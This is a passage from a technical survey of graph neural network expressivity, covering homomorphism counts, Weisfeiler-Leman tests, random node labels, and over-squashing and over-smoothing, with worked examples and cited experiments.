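For the triangle with a tail, the counts for s = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 18 and 44. If we know that no node has more than three neighbours, this gives three equations:

N_1 + 2 N_2 + 3 N_3 = 8

N_1 + 4 N_2 + 9 N_3 = 18

N_1 + 8 N_2 + 27 N_3 = 44

The only solution is N_1 = 1, N_2 = 2 and N_3 = 1, which matches the degrees 2, 2, 3 and 1. For greater depths, Dell and colleagues set up a similar system whose unknowns are the numbers of nodes with each possible unfolding tree of that depth, and show that it can always be solved. Trees of height up to n − 1 are enough to characterise an n-node graph in this sense.

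The theorem implies that colour refinement can check whether two graphs agree on all of the infinitely many counts hom(T, G) in time of order (n + m) log n, where m is the number of edges. Surprisingly, every known method for computing just one of these counts takes quadratic time when T is part of the input.

Other families of patterns lead to other notions of when two graphs look alike. Dell and colleagues and *The Complexity of Homomorphism Reconstruction Revisited* (2026) describe several:

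| Patterns F | What equal counts for all these F mean |
|---|---|
| Paths | The graphs have equally many walks of every length |
| Trees | Colour refinement does not distinguish the graphs |
| Cycles | The edge matrices have the same eigenvalues, equally often |
| Planar graphs | The graphs are quantum isomorphic, a weaker relation than isomorphism |
| All graphs | The graphs are isomorphic |

Paths are weaker than trees: Dell and colleagues give two graphs with the same number of walks of every length that colour refinement can nevertheless distinguish. So a network that only counted walks would miss some of what message passing can see. (*Topological and Geometric Perspectives on Homomorphism Indistinguishability*, from October 2026, approaches the table from the right-hand side. *Topological and Geometric Perspectives on Homomorphism Indistinguishability* (2026) lists conditions that hold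 exactly for those relations between graphs that come from homomorphism counts over a broad type of pattern class.)

In *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measure of what an architecture can do. An architecture's homomorphism expressivity is the family of all patterns whose homomorphism counts in a graph can be determined from the network's output for that graph. The definition also requires that these counts determine the output. For message-passing networks with enough layers and no information lost in them, the family is exactly the forests (graphs without cycles). For any pattern with a cycle, there are therefore two graphs that have different homomorphism counts for that pattern but produce the same output. This measure is more informative than a comparison of two architectures on a few example graphs, because it identifies which patterns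 one captures and the other misses.

### From maps back to copies

Homomorphism counts also explain why the list of countable subgraphs is so short. Consider a path of four nodes, v_1 to v_4. A homomorphism of this path is a three-step walk, and the walk traces a copy of the path only if its four nodes are all different. To count the copies, one has to subtract the walks that visit a node twice:

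- v_1 = v_3 leaves a three-node path, and so does v_2 = v_4.
- Both at once leave a single edge, which one therefore subtracts twice and has to add back once.
- v_1 = v_4 leaves a triangle.

With P_k for the path of k nodes and C_3 for the triangle, the number of copies is therefore

½ (hom(P_4, G) − 2 hom(P_3, G) + hom(P_2, G) − hom(C_3, G))

The factor ½ corrects for counting each copy twice, once in each direction. For the six-node ring, the formula gives ½ (48 − 48 + 12 − 0) = 6, and for the two triangles it gives ½ (48 − 48 + 12 − 12) = 0. The first three terms count trees and are the same for both graphs. Only the triangle term differs, and the network cannot compute it.

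Merging nodes of F in this way produces its homomorphic images, and the subgraph count of F is a weighted sum of their homomorphism counts. The weights are never zero and the terms cannot cancel one another, so colour refinement determines the subgraph count only if every homomorphic image of F is a forest. Zhang and colleagues use the same relation to determine which patterns several more powerful architectures can count. *Homomorphism Indistinguishability and Game Comonads for Restricted Conjunction and Requantification* (2025) extends the test to versions of refinement that stop after a fixed number of rounds.

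Arvind and colleagues' list for counting follows quickly. Stars pass the test, because merging nodes of a star only produces a smaller star. A pattern with a cycle fails, because every pattern is one of its own images. A forest that contains a four-node path also fails, because merging the ends of the path creates a triangle. The remaining patterns consist of two or more separate stars. If they have at least three edges in total, some three of those edges can be merged into a triangle, so they fail too. The only other pattern is two separate edges, which passes.

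The theorem on trees also has a version for stronger tests. The k-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test (k-WL) colours groups of k nodes instead of single nodes. Dell and colleagues prove that it distinguishes two graphs exactly when their homomorphism counts differ for some pattern of tree width at most k. Tree width measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is 1 for trees with at least one edge, 2 for cycles and n − 1 for a clique of n nodes.

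Arvind and colleagues show that with k = 2, the test can count cycles of up to seven nodes as subgraphs. It cannot count longer ones because of their homomorphic images. The 4-clique has tree width 3, and a closed walk that covers all six of its edges must repeat at least two of them, because three edges meet at every node. Such a walk takes at least eight steps, so a cycle of eight nodes has the 4-clique as an image, but a cycle of seven is too short. The test also cannot count 4-cliques, or even detect whether a graph contains one.

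A 5-clique has tree width 4, and none of its nodes can be merged because they are all joined. Four-dimensional refinement is therefore enough to count 5-cliques, but it needs a colour for every ordered group of four nodes. Each 20-node graph in the 2009 experiment would need 160,000 colours, compared with 20 for the original network.

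## What do extra node labels buy?

If all nodes of a connected graph carry different labels, they all have different unfolding trees, so a graph neural network can in principle represent every function on such graphs. The labels can be arbitrary, such as random numbers, or another program can compute them from the graph. Arbitrary labels take almost no computation to produce, but the network's output may depend on which labels were chosen.

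### Marking half the nodes

Scarselli and colleagues tried arbitrary labels in 2009 on a task called "half-hot". The input is a regular graph with an even number of nodes, and the network has to mark exactly half of them. Without labels this is impossible, because all nodes have the same unfolding tree and the network therefore marks either all or none.

In the experiment, each node had a random label made of five integers. If the graph is connected and no two nodes share a label, one suitable function orders the nodes by label and marks the first half. This function preserves unfolding equivalence because each node's unfolding tree determines the whole graph.

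The data consisted of 300 regular graphs with 4 to 10 nodes. The network marked exactly half the nodes on 38% of the graphs, and its count was off by more than two nodes on only 2%.

These figures look less impressive next to the results of marking each node by a fair coin flip, a baseline that is not from the 2009 paper. On a graph with n nodes, the probability of marking exactly half is C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ, which is 37.5% for four nodes, 31.3% for six, 27.3% for eight and 24.6% for ten. If the four sizes are equally common, coin flips mark exactly half the nodes on about 30% of the graphs and miss by more than two nodes on about 5%. A network could match this baseline without using the edges, for example by marking every node whose first integer is above the median. So the labels made the task representable, but the network learned little of it.

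All nodes on a ring are interchangeable, so only the labels can determine which half to mark. Labels can also help a network determine whether a node lies on a triangle, but that answer should be the same for every labelling.

### Random numbers on the ring and the triangles

Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020), in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*, add a random number to each node's label and draw new numbers every time the network runs. A node's number can then show where the node reappears in its own unfolding tree. The third level of the tree lists the ends of all three-step walks from the node. In a triangle, two of the eight walks return to the starting node, so its number appears at that level. In the six-node ring, the walks end at the two neighbours or the opposite node, so the starting node's number is missing unless one of those three nodes has the same number. Sato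 and colleagues used 100 possible values in their experiments, so the chance of a match is about 3%.

The check only compares the numbers, so it works for any draw of them. Sato and colleagues prove a general version for graphs with a bounded number of neighbours per node and finitely many possible labels. For any distance L and any collection of local structures, there is a network that, with high probability, outputs more than 0.5 at nodes whose surroundings up to L steps belong to the collection and less than 0.5 at all others. The same weights work on graphs of every size.

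Random numbers also help with tasks like half-hot, in which the network has to choose between interchangeable nodes. Another such task is finding a small dominating set, which is a set of nodes such that every other node has a neighbour in it. One node is enough in a clique, but a network without random numbers must select all the nodes or none. A network with random numbers can imitate a greedy algorithm that uses them to break ties. If no node has more than three neighbours, the set it finds is at most about 2.08 times as large as the smallest one, whereas the best guaranteed factor without random numbers is 4.

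Sato and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random graphs in which every node has three neighbours, so a network without random numbers can do no better than chance. They measured the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive node a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. When the task was to identify nodes on triangles, adding random numbers raised the AUC from 0.5 to 0.908 on new graphs with 20 nodes, the size used in training, and to 0.926 on graphs with 100 nodes. When the task was to identify nodes in the greedy dominating set, the AUC reached about 0.81 at both sizes.

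The gains on real molecules and proteins were much smaller. On one set of chemical compounds, for example, the score rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Sato and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nodes in such data have different numbers of neighbours, which is already enough to tell most of them apart.

### Every function, with high probability

With random labels, a network can approximate every function on graphs of bounded size, as Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*. Let f be any function that gives one number per graph and does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. For all n, ε and δ, there is a layered network F with a readout such that

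P(|f(G) − F(G, R)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ for every graph G with at most n nodes

where R stands for the random labels. This looks like the 2009 guarantee, but here the probability refers to the labels and not to the graphs. No graph is left out, and a user who distrusts one answer can run the network again with new labels and take the median.

The proof needs all labels in a graph to be different. If the labels of N nodes are drawn at random from M equally likely values, the probability that any two match is at most N²/M, so with ten nodes and 10,000 values it is below 1%. Once all labels differ, a sentence of first-order logic with counting and only two variables describes the graph completely, and a network with readouts can evaluate such sentences. The network for f has to check a long list of these descriptions, so it can be extremely large.

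*Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber, 2026) extends the result to measurable functions with one output per node, on directed graphs whose nodes and edges carry real-valued labels. The probability in the theorem is over both the graphs and the random labels. The theorem is close to the 2009 theorem without the condition on unfolding trees, except that it fixes the number of nodes. One layer is enough if it includes a sum over all nodes.

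### How much depth and width identifiers need

A unique identifier for each node, such as its number in a list, serves the same purpose as a random label. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, proves that a network with identifiers can compute every computable function on connected graphs under three conditions: the functions inside its layers can compute anything computable, the number of layers is at least the graph's diameter, and the node states can be of any size. Each node can then collect a description of the whole graph and work out its answer alone.

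Limits on the size of the network change this considerably. Suppose it has d layers, w numbers per state and no readout, and each number has about log n bits. To detect a cycle of a given length on the hardest graphs with n nodes, the product dw must be at least of order

- √n / log n for even lengths from 4 upwards
- n / log n for odd lengths from 5 upwards

Every node in a five-node cycle is within two steps of all the others, but two layers of fixed width are not enough to detect the cycle. Nodes must pass on the identifiers they have received, and a small state can hold only a few of them.

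Loukas trained 240 networks to decide whether a graph contains a cycle of four nodes. The best ones were perfect on new graphs with up to 16 nodes. On larger graphs, none exceeded 95% accuracy, and the best fell below 80% on the largest, although the cycle still had only four nodes.

The networks succeeded on the smaller graphs only if the identifiers were consistent, meaning that all graphs had the same set of nodes and each node kept its identifier. When the identifiers changed from graph to graph, the networks did not generalise to new graphs. Consistent identifiers make sense for data such as a fixed set of web pages, but not for different molecules, which have no atoms in common.

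### When the output depends on the labels

Renumbering the nodes of a graph while the random numbers stay in the same rows of the data matrix can change which random number each node receives, and so change the output. If the random numbers are independent draws from one distribution, the output's probability distribution stays the same, and therefore so does its average over all draws.

Computing this average exactly is rarely possible. With the identifiers 1 to N, it requires one run for each of the N! orders, which is 3,628,800 runs for ten nodes. Gonon and colleagues instead propose averaging over a limited number of random draws, and they prove that the resulting network can still approximate every measurable function in their setting. Its output depends less and less on the labels as the number of draws grows.

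Averaging over labellings works for the triangle task but fails on the half-hot task. If a network marks exactly three nodes of a six-node ring under every labelling, its average output is 1/2 at every node because the nodes are interchangeable, so the average doesn't pick out three nodes.

Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* that networks often fail to learn to give the same answer for every draw, even when training keeps drawing new numbers. They ran trained networks with 10,000 draws per example and measured how often the most common prediction occurred. For one network that predicted whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier, this share was about 50% on the training data. That is the lowest possible value for a yes-or-no question, so the random numbers largely determined the prediction.

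They also prove where a designer can demand independence from the numbers. If the states after every layer have to be independent of them, the network can compute nothing that it could not compute without them. If only the final states have to be, it can still detect triangles, by passing the numbers along in two layers and comparing them in the third. Their method, ICON, therefore adds a penalty on the final states only:

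loss = task error + ‖H₁ − H₂‖² / (n s)

H₁ and H₂ contain the final states for two different draws, n is the number of nodes, and s is the number of components per state.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested the penalty on the triangle task, using graphs with 100 nodes in which a few nodes have very many neighbours. These are the accuracies of a simple sum network:

| Labels | New graphs like the training graphs | New graphs with more edges |
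|---|---|---|
| All the same | 75.4% | 53.7% |
| Random | 74.9% | 57.0% |
| Random, with the penalty | 88.5% | 78.2% |

Random numbers alone made little difference here, whereas in Sato and colleagues' experiment they raised the score from chance level to about 0.9. The difference may come from the data. Sato and colleagues trained on 1,000 graphs in which only the random numbers could help, while Bechler-Speicher and colleagues had only 100 graphs in total, and the number of neighbours already gave their network some information about triangles.

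On all six real datasets, adding random numbers without the penalty lowered the score of the same sum network. With the penalty, networks with random numbers beat the same networks without them in 23 of 30 combinations of architecture and dataset, but a better test score does not prove that the task required the extra expressive power.

Other methods reduce the dependence in different ways. The synthetic dataset PATTERN comes with random features that its makers drew only once. *Global Attention Improves Graph Networks Generalization* (2020) reports that redrawing them for every run improved all the models tested. *Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally* (2025) notes that if each node receives several random numbers, their order is arbitrary too. Its proposed architecture treats all these numbers alike, so it does not have to learn this symmetry from data.

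### Labels computed from the graph

A program can also choose labels that depend only on the graph's structure. The most informative choice is a canonical numbering, which numbers the nodes of any two isomorphic graphs in the same way. *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features* (2022) proves that a deep enough sum network with canonical numbers can distinguish any two non-isomorphic graphs. The proof relies on Loukas's theorem, which assumes connected graphs. However, once the program has computed the canonical numbers, it can test two graphs for isomorphism without the network by comparing their numbered edge lists.

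Bouritsas, Frasca and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting*, add less information. They count how often each node occurs in certain small patterns and give the network these counts as labels. The number of triangles through a node is 0 in the six-node ring and 1 in the two triangles, so the network can distinguish them. But this label does not help distinguish an unlabelled ring of eight nodes from two rings of four, because none of these nodes lies on a triangle.

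Someone therefore has to choose the right patterns in advance, and checking every set of k nodes for a pattern takes on the order of n^k steps. Bouritsas and colleagues prove that pattern counts increase expressive power, and they report what were then the best results on real data. Sato and colleagues object that there may be too many relevant patterns to list. They prefer random numbers because the network can learn the relevant patterns itself.

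Positional encodings describe where a node is in the graph. A common version uses the Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. Its eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 for the six-node ring and 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 for the two triangles. The number of zeros equals the number of components, so these values show that only the ring is connected. But some non-isomorphic graphs have the same eigenvalues.

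The eigenvectors have one entry per node, so they can serve as node labels. For the eigenvalue 1 on the ring, one possible pair of eigenvectors gives node j the numbers cos(60° × j) and sin(60° × j), which place the six nodes evenly around a circle. Rotating the circle by any angle gives another valid pair. The labels are therefore partly arbitrary, and the output may depend on which pair is chosen, as it does with random numbers.

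Scarselli and colleagues advise putting missing information into the graph. With computed labels, this works only if someone knows what is missing and can compute it in practice.

### Subgraphs, pairs and triples

A network can also distinguish more graphs without new labels if it processes more than the original graph and its single nodes. In *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks*, Bevilacqua, Frasca and colleagues (2021) represent a graph as a set of its subgraphs, obtained, for example, by deleting each node in turn. Deleting any node from the six-node ring leaves a path of five nodes, while deleting any node from the two triangles leaves a triangle and a separate edge. Message passing distinguishes these results after two rounds, because the node next to each end of the path has two neighbours, while each node of the separate edge is next to a node with only one.

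This scheme requires n runs for a graph with n nodes. To reduce the number of runs, Bevilacqua and colleagues propose using only a random sample of the subgraphs.

Higher-order networks imitate the k-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test. For k = 2, the test colours each ordered pair of nodes (u, v), at first only by whether u and v are the same node, joined or not joined. Each round then updates the colour of (u, v) using the colours of (u, w) and (w, v) for every node w. In a triangle, the third node is joined to both ends of any edge. In the six-node ring, no node is, so one round is enough to tell the graphs apart.

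Neither approach can solve the half-hot task on a ring, because both treat interchangeable nodes alike. Only labels that involve an arbitrary choice can distinguish such nodes.

Abboud and colleagues compared random labels with higher-order networks on EXP, a dataset of 600 pairs of graphs. Each graph encodes a logical formula, and the network must decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. The answer is yes for one graph in each pair and no for the other. Colour refinement cannot distinguish the two graphs in any pair, but the two-dimensional test always can.

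| Network | What has a state | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | single nodes | 50% |
| GCN with random labels | single nodes | 96.6% to 98.0% |
| 3-GCN | all sets of three nodes | 99.7% |
| 1-2-3-GCN-L | single nodes, and connected sets of two or three | 50% |
| PPGN | pairs of nodes | 50% |

The range for random labels comes from four different distributions. With 64 numbers per state, the GCN needs 3,200 numbers for a 50-node graph and the 3-GCN needs 1,254,400. But the 3-GCN took about 10 passes through the training data, while the networks with random labels took more than 100 and needed careful tuning.

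Random labels work better alongside the original labels than in place of them. In a second dataset, Abboud and colleagues altered half of the pairs so that colour refinement could distinguish them. A network with only random labels scored below 60% on these easier pairs, because its labels no longer distinguished variable nodes from clause nodes. A network whose labels were half random and half informative scored 100% on both kinds of pair.

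The two higher-order networks that scored 50% failed for different reasons. 1-2-3-GCN-L ignores disconnected sets of three nodes, which is where the graphs in each pair differ. PPGN has the full power of the two-dimensional test, so suitable weights exist, but training did not find them.

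## Does training find the functions the theorem promises?

In 2009, Scarselli and colleagues expected training failures like PPGN's on EXP, cautioning that the architecture and local minima may limit what a network learns. At a local minimum, no small change to the weights reduces the error, although better weights exist elsewhere. They compared the difficulty to learning long-term dependencies in recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step. If the output depends on an early item, gradient descent has to trace the error back through every later step. In a graph neural network, it has to do the same through every layer between two nodes, and the message mixes with others in each layer.

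### Too many leaves for one vector

An unfolding tree with two branches at every node has 2^r leaves at depth r, but the state at its root has the same number of components however deep the tree is. Alon and Yahav call the resulting loss of information over-squashing (*On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, 2020).

The test uses a binary tree whose edges all point towards the root. Each leaf has a letter and some number of blue neighbours. The root also has blue neighbours, and the network has to output the letter of the leaf with the same number of them. The pairing of letters with numbers changes from graph to graph, so the information from all the leaves has to reach the root.

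Alon and Yahav measured accuracy on the training graphs, so a low score means the network failed to fit them. At depth 3, all four types of network fitted them perfectly. At depth 4, the averaging network GCN reached only 70%, and the sum network of Xu and colleagues also scored below 100%. The gated network of Li and colleagues still reached 100%, as did GAT, which weights each incoming message according to the state of the node that receives it. At depth 5, none of the four reached 100%.

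Alon and Yahav attribute the difference to the last step. GCN and the sum network add the two messages arriving at the root before comparing them with the root's own number, so a single vector has to hold the information from all the leaves. GAT can use the root's number to pick the message from the relevant half of the tree, so its vectors only have to hold the information from half of the leaves. Halving the number of leaves is equivalent to making the tree one level shallower, which matches the results.

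If the 32 leaves at depth 5 all have different letters and different numbers, there are 32! ways to match letters to numbers. Recording one takes about 118 bits, which fit in four 32-bit numbers. So at this depth, the hard part is probably finding weights that pack the match into the state and read it out again.

On larger graphs the room itself can run out. *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* restates a bound by Loukas on how much two parts of a graph can exchange:

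capacity ≤ (number of edges between the parts) × Σ min(a_m, w_m) + Σ γ_m, summed over the layers m

Here w_m is the number of components in a state, a_m is the number in an aggregated message, and γ_m is the size of any state that all nodes share. *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also shows that, as a consequence, the capacity needed to identify a graph up to isomorphism grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of nodes, or at least in proportion to the number of nodes for trees.

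For example, suppose a single edge joins two halves of 500 nodes each, and the network has five layers, 64 numbers per state and no shared state. At most 320 numbers can cross the edge, or 10,240 bits at 32 bits per number. Identifying one graph among all those with 500 nodes takes about 121,000 bits, so no training method can make the nodes in one half respond to the full structure of the other. The 2009 theorem avoids this limit only because its states are exact real numbers.

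To look for over-squashing in real data, Alon and Yahav took networks that other researchers had tuned and joined every pair of nodes by an edge in the last layer only. On QM9, a set of about 130,000 small molecules, this reduced the average error by 40% to 47%, depending on the type of network. The change adds no weights, but besides widening a bottleneck, it connects atoms that were too far apart for the original layers to link. The gain therefore shows that the networks lacked information from distant atoms, but it doesn't show that over-squashing was the reason.

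### How strongly one node affects another

A derivative gives a more exact measure. If changing the label of node u by a small amount changes the state of node v by only a thousandth of that, v is nearly insensitive to u. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, prove the following bound for a network with m layers:

‖∂x_v(m)/∂x_u(0)‖ ≤ (c w p)^m × (S^m)_vu

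The first factor depends only on the network, with c the steepest slope of the activation function, w the largest weight and p the number of components per state. The second depends on the graph through S, the matrix each layer uses to combine a node's state with those of its neighbours. For GCN on a graph where all nodes have the same number of neighbours, (S^m)_vu is the probability that a random walk of m steps from v ends at u.

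On a ring, take two opposite nodes that are r steps apart. A random walk reaches one from the other in r steps by going clockwise all the way or anticlockwise all the way, and each of these has a probability of 2^(−r). The second factor is therefore 2^(−(r−1)). Di Giovanni and colleagues compare the ring with two other families of graphs, a ring with extra crossing edges and a clique with a path attached:

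| Graph | Second factor | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed ring | (3/2)^(−(r−1)) | 0.20 | 0.026 |
| Ring | 2^(−(r−1)) | 0.063 | 0.0020 |
| Clique with a path | 2^(−(r−2)) / (r√(r−2)) | 0.014 | 0.00014 |

They then trained four types of network, each with r layers, to copy a label from one node to another at distance r. As expected from the table, all four did worst on the clique with a path, better on the ring, and best on the crossed ring. The same type of network could be perfect on one graph and no better than guessing on another at the same distance and depth, so the number of layers alone cannot explain the failures.

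One possible remedy is to use wider states or larger weights, which increase the first factor and so raise the bound. Wider states did let GCN copy labels over longer distances. But the first factor is the same for every pair of nodes, so nearby nodes still outweigh distant ones. Di Giovanni and colleagues also warn that these changes may make the network generalise worse.

More layers help up to a point. In a very deep network, the gradient of the error with respect to a weight in an early layer can shrink by a constant factor q per layer. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that this happens when q = c μ (c_r + c_a) is below 1. Here μ bounds how much a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and c_r and c_a are the shares of a node's own state and of its neighbours' states. With q = 0.9, fifty layers reduce the bound on the gradient to about 0.5% of its original size.

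They conclude from this that depth generally cannot fix over-squashing, though they allow that it might in an intermediate range. *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?* (2023) reports an experiment in that range. The task depends on two nodes at most 14 steps apart, so seven layers are enough for their messages to meet. Test error still kept falling well beyond seven layers, and the best networks had 16 or 32.

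*On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* also compares graph neural networks with recurrent networks. It finds that standard graph neural networks are prone to extreme gradient vanishing after only a few layers, and that an update borrowed from recurrent state-space models reduces the problem without adding trainable weights. For tasks that require information from distant nodes, it recommends combining such an update with extra edges in the graph.

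### Two kinds of bottleneck

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, object that the word "over-squashing" now covers two different bottlenecks. One is computational, and they measure it by the size of the tree of messages that a node receives. This is the unfolding tree, which on the six-node ring has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries below the root at depth 3. The other is topological, such as a single edge between two halves of a graph.

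A graph can have a narrow passage without fast-growing unfolding trees, or the reverse. A large square grid, for example, has no narrow passage, but its unfolding trees grow about fourfold with each level. The remedies can conflict. Adding edges to widen a narrow passage gives every unfolding tree more branches, and removing messages to shrink the trees may cut the only route between two distant nodes.

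A large unfolding tree is a problem only when the task requires the network to keep many of the messages apart, as Alon and Yahav's test does with its letters and numbers. A node with 1,000 neighbours receives 1,000 messages in one layer, but if each message is a one, their sum still counts the neighbours exactly.

### States that become alike

Repeated averaging makes the states of different nodes more and more similar, which is called over-smoothing. Take the triangle with a tail once more, with the labels 4, 0, 8 and 4, and let each layer replace a node's number with the average over the node and its neighbours:

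| Layer | A | B | C | D | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.38 | 4.75 | 0.58 |

All four numbers approach 4.33, and in the long run each layer multiplies the differences by about 0.56. GCN scales its averages differently, so its states approach values that depend on the number of neighbours, but they do so at the same rate. With weights in the layers, the bound that Oono and Suzuki proved in 2019 is

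d(k) ≤ s λ d(k−1)

where d(k) is the distance of the states after layer k from this uninformative pattern. The number λ belongs to the graph and is about 0.56 here, and s is the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector. If sλ is below 1, the states collapse at an exponential rate.

In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) trained networks of different depths to sort the publications in Cora by topic. GCNII, a version of GCN, mixes the starting vectors back in at every layer, much as the 2009 network feeds the labels into every round.

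| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 77.1% | 74.3% | 36.0% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| GCNII | 76.3% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 67.3% | 76.3% |

GCN's scores are identical from 16 layers onwards, which suggests that it put all publications into the same class. GCNII mostly avoids this collapse, but it does no better with 64 layers than with two. On most of the other datasets, too, extra depth helped little once a network avoided the collapse. Kormann and colleagues conclude that these tasks depend mainly on a node's immediate surroundings, so distant nodes add mostly noise. They argue that over-squashing matters little on such data for the same reason, and the changes they tested to counter it brought no significant gains. Their conclusion covers the standard benchmarks but not tasks like the tree of letters, where the answer depends on distant nodes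 by design.

### Does smoothing cause the loss of accuracy?

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica argue that over-smoothing does not affect all networks and does not explain why deep ones do badly. A common measure of smoothness is the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared differences between the states of neighbouring nodes. In their experiments on Cora, GCN's energy collapsed as depth increased, but it exploded when they doubled all the weights. The sum network's energy exploded even with its original weights.

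In the small example, doubling makes the differences grow without making any node easier to classify. The factor per layer rises from 0.56 to 1.13, but the value that all nodes approach also doubles in every layer, so the differences shrink relative to that value just as before.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica argue that what matters is whether a classifier can still separate the states of different classes. If all nodes of one class collapse to one point and all nodes of another class to a second point, the states are extremely smooth and classification is easy. Accuracy can also fall without collapse. They cite a comparison of GCN with and without a bias term (a learned constant that each layer adds), in which both versions lose accuracy as they get deeper, but only the one without the bias collapses.

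*Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* also criticises the Dirichlet energy, arguing that it is informative only for very deep networks, whereas typical ones lose accuracy with as few as ten layers. It proposes instead measuring the effective rank of the states, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The paper therefore defends over-smoothing as an explanation but redefines the term.

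Smoothing can also stop training. Kormann and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Keriven describes "backward over-smoothing". The errors travel back through the same averages as the states, so they become alike too. If half of the nodes have the target 0, half have the target 1, and all their states are nearly equal, training the last layer makes the output about 1/2 everywhere. The errors are then +1/2 at half of the nodes and −1/2 at the others, and they largely cancel when earlier layers average them. According to Keriven, the gradients then vanish in every layer, so gradient descent stops although the network has learned almost nothing.

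### Different trees, nearly equal states

Amir and colleagues proved that, for real-valued labels, two nodes with different unfolding trees can have nearly equal states. *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?* (2023) studies this with pairs of graphs that differ only in the label of one leaf. Each graph is a clique joined by an edge to the root of a small tree. The paper measures how the accuracy of a trained sum network varies with the resulting difference between the states and with state width.

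If the clique has 20 nodes and the tree branches in two at both levels, most clique nodes are four steps from the changed leaf. From each of these nodes there are 130,744 four-step walks, and only one ends at that leaf. Suppose all labels are 1, except that the changed leaf has a 2 in the second copy. A network that sums the neighbours' states in each of four layers then computes 130,744 for such a node in the first copy and 130,745 in the second. The node's two copies are different under both colour refinement and the theorem.

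A small gap makes learning slow. Take two states, −δ/2 and δ/2, with the targets −1/2 and 1/2, and let the output be the state times a single weight that starts at 0. If gradient descent minimises half the sum of squared errors with step size η, each step multiplies the remaining error by

1 − ηδ²/2

With η = 1, halving the error takes one step if δ is 1, about 138 steps if δ is 0.1 and almost 14,000 if δ is 0.01. A larger step size would help if nothing else varied, but real states also differ by much larger amounts in other features, such as the number of neighbours. A step size large enough to learn the small gap quickly would make the weights for those features diverge.

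Rounding can remove the gap altogether. Half precision, a 16-bit format that many people use for training, cannot represent numbers above 65,504. If the network scales its states down to about 1, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.001 apart, so the two states round to the same number. Single precision, which uses 32 bits, can represent both 130,744 and 130,745. But if the changed leaf were two steps further away, the sum would be about 47 million, where single precision can represent only every fourth integer, so the difference of 1 would usually disappear.

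### How hard is a task for message passing?

In *What Expressivity Theory Misses*, Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2025) found that colour refinement distinguishes all non-isomorphic graphs in six common benchmark datasets and more than 99.99% of the graphs in a seventh. On such data, a network's accuracy therefore depends mostly on how well training uses the differences that message passing can already detect.

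Kemper and colleagues propose a measure of how difficult this is. They run colour refinement but let each message get lost at random. If node v has d neighbours, a message to v from any of them survives with probability 1/(d + 1), and so does v's record of its own previous colour. The message passing complexity of a task f at node v is then

MPC = −log P(the colour of v after L rounds still determines f)

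If even complete colours do not determine the answer, the probability is 0 and the complexity is infinite. This happens when detecting triangles on the unlabelled six-node ring, so the measure keeps the impossibility results of the earlier theory. The complexity is finite for every task where complete colours do determine the answer.

Suppose every node has three neighbours, and the output at v has to be the label of a marked node five steps away. If the network has five layers and only one shortest route joins the two nodes, all five messages along it have to survive. This happens with probability (1/4)^5, or about 0.001, which gives a complexity of 6.9 (with natural logarithms). Each further step adds about 1.4 to the complexity.

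Kemper and colleagues trained five-layer networks on this task. Five layers are enough in theory for distance 5, but every type of network failed at that distance except a GCN with a hub (or "virtual node"), which brings all nodes within two steps of each other. Some of the networks that failed can distinguish more graphs than this GCN can.

A still simpler task is to output the node's own label. On random graphs in which every node has three neighbours, most networks became less accurate at this as they got deeper, and the complexity rose accordingly. GraphSAGE remained perfectly accurate at every depth, as did CIN, which also passes messages through edges and rings. Kemper and colleagues attribute these two networks' accuracy to connections that carry a node's state past each layer unchanged, which their measure leaves out.

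That exception shows a limit of the measure. Trained networks do not lose messages at random, and the measure's formula includes neither the weights nor the training algorithm. Kemper and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare tasks or architectures, because a single value does not show whether a network will succeed.

In the third test, a network must output the labels of all nodes on a ring that passes through a given node. All nodes have different labels, so every network that matches colour refinement can represent the answer. For a ring of s nodes in a graph where every node has r neighbours, the complexity is at least s log r for standard networks. It is at most ⌈s/2⌉ log(r + 1) for the network of Bouritsas and colleagues, whose labels include counts of small patterns. With s = 6 and r = 4, these bounds are 8.3 and 4.8. For CIN and FragNet, which add a node for each ring,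 the complexity grows only logarithmically with ring size.

The accuracy of the trained networks followed this order on both random graphs and the molecules of the ZINC dataset. The networks that did well received the rings from a program that found them before training, so they did not have to learn to detect rings.

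## Does a learned function hold on new graphs?

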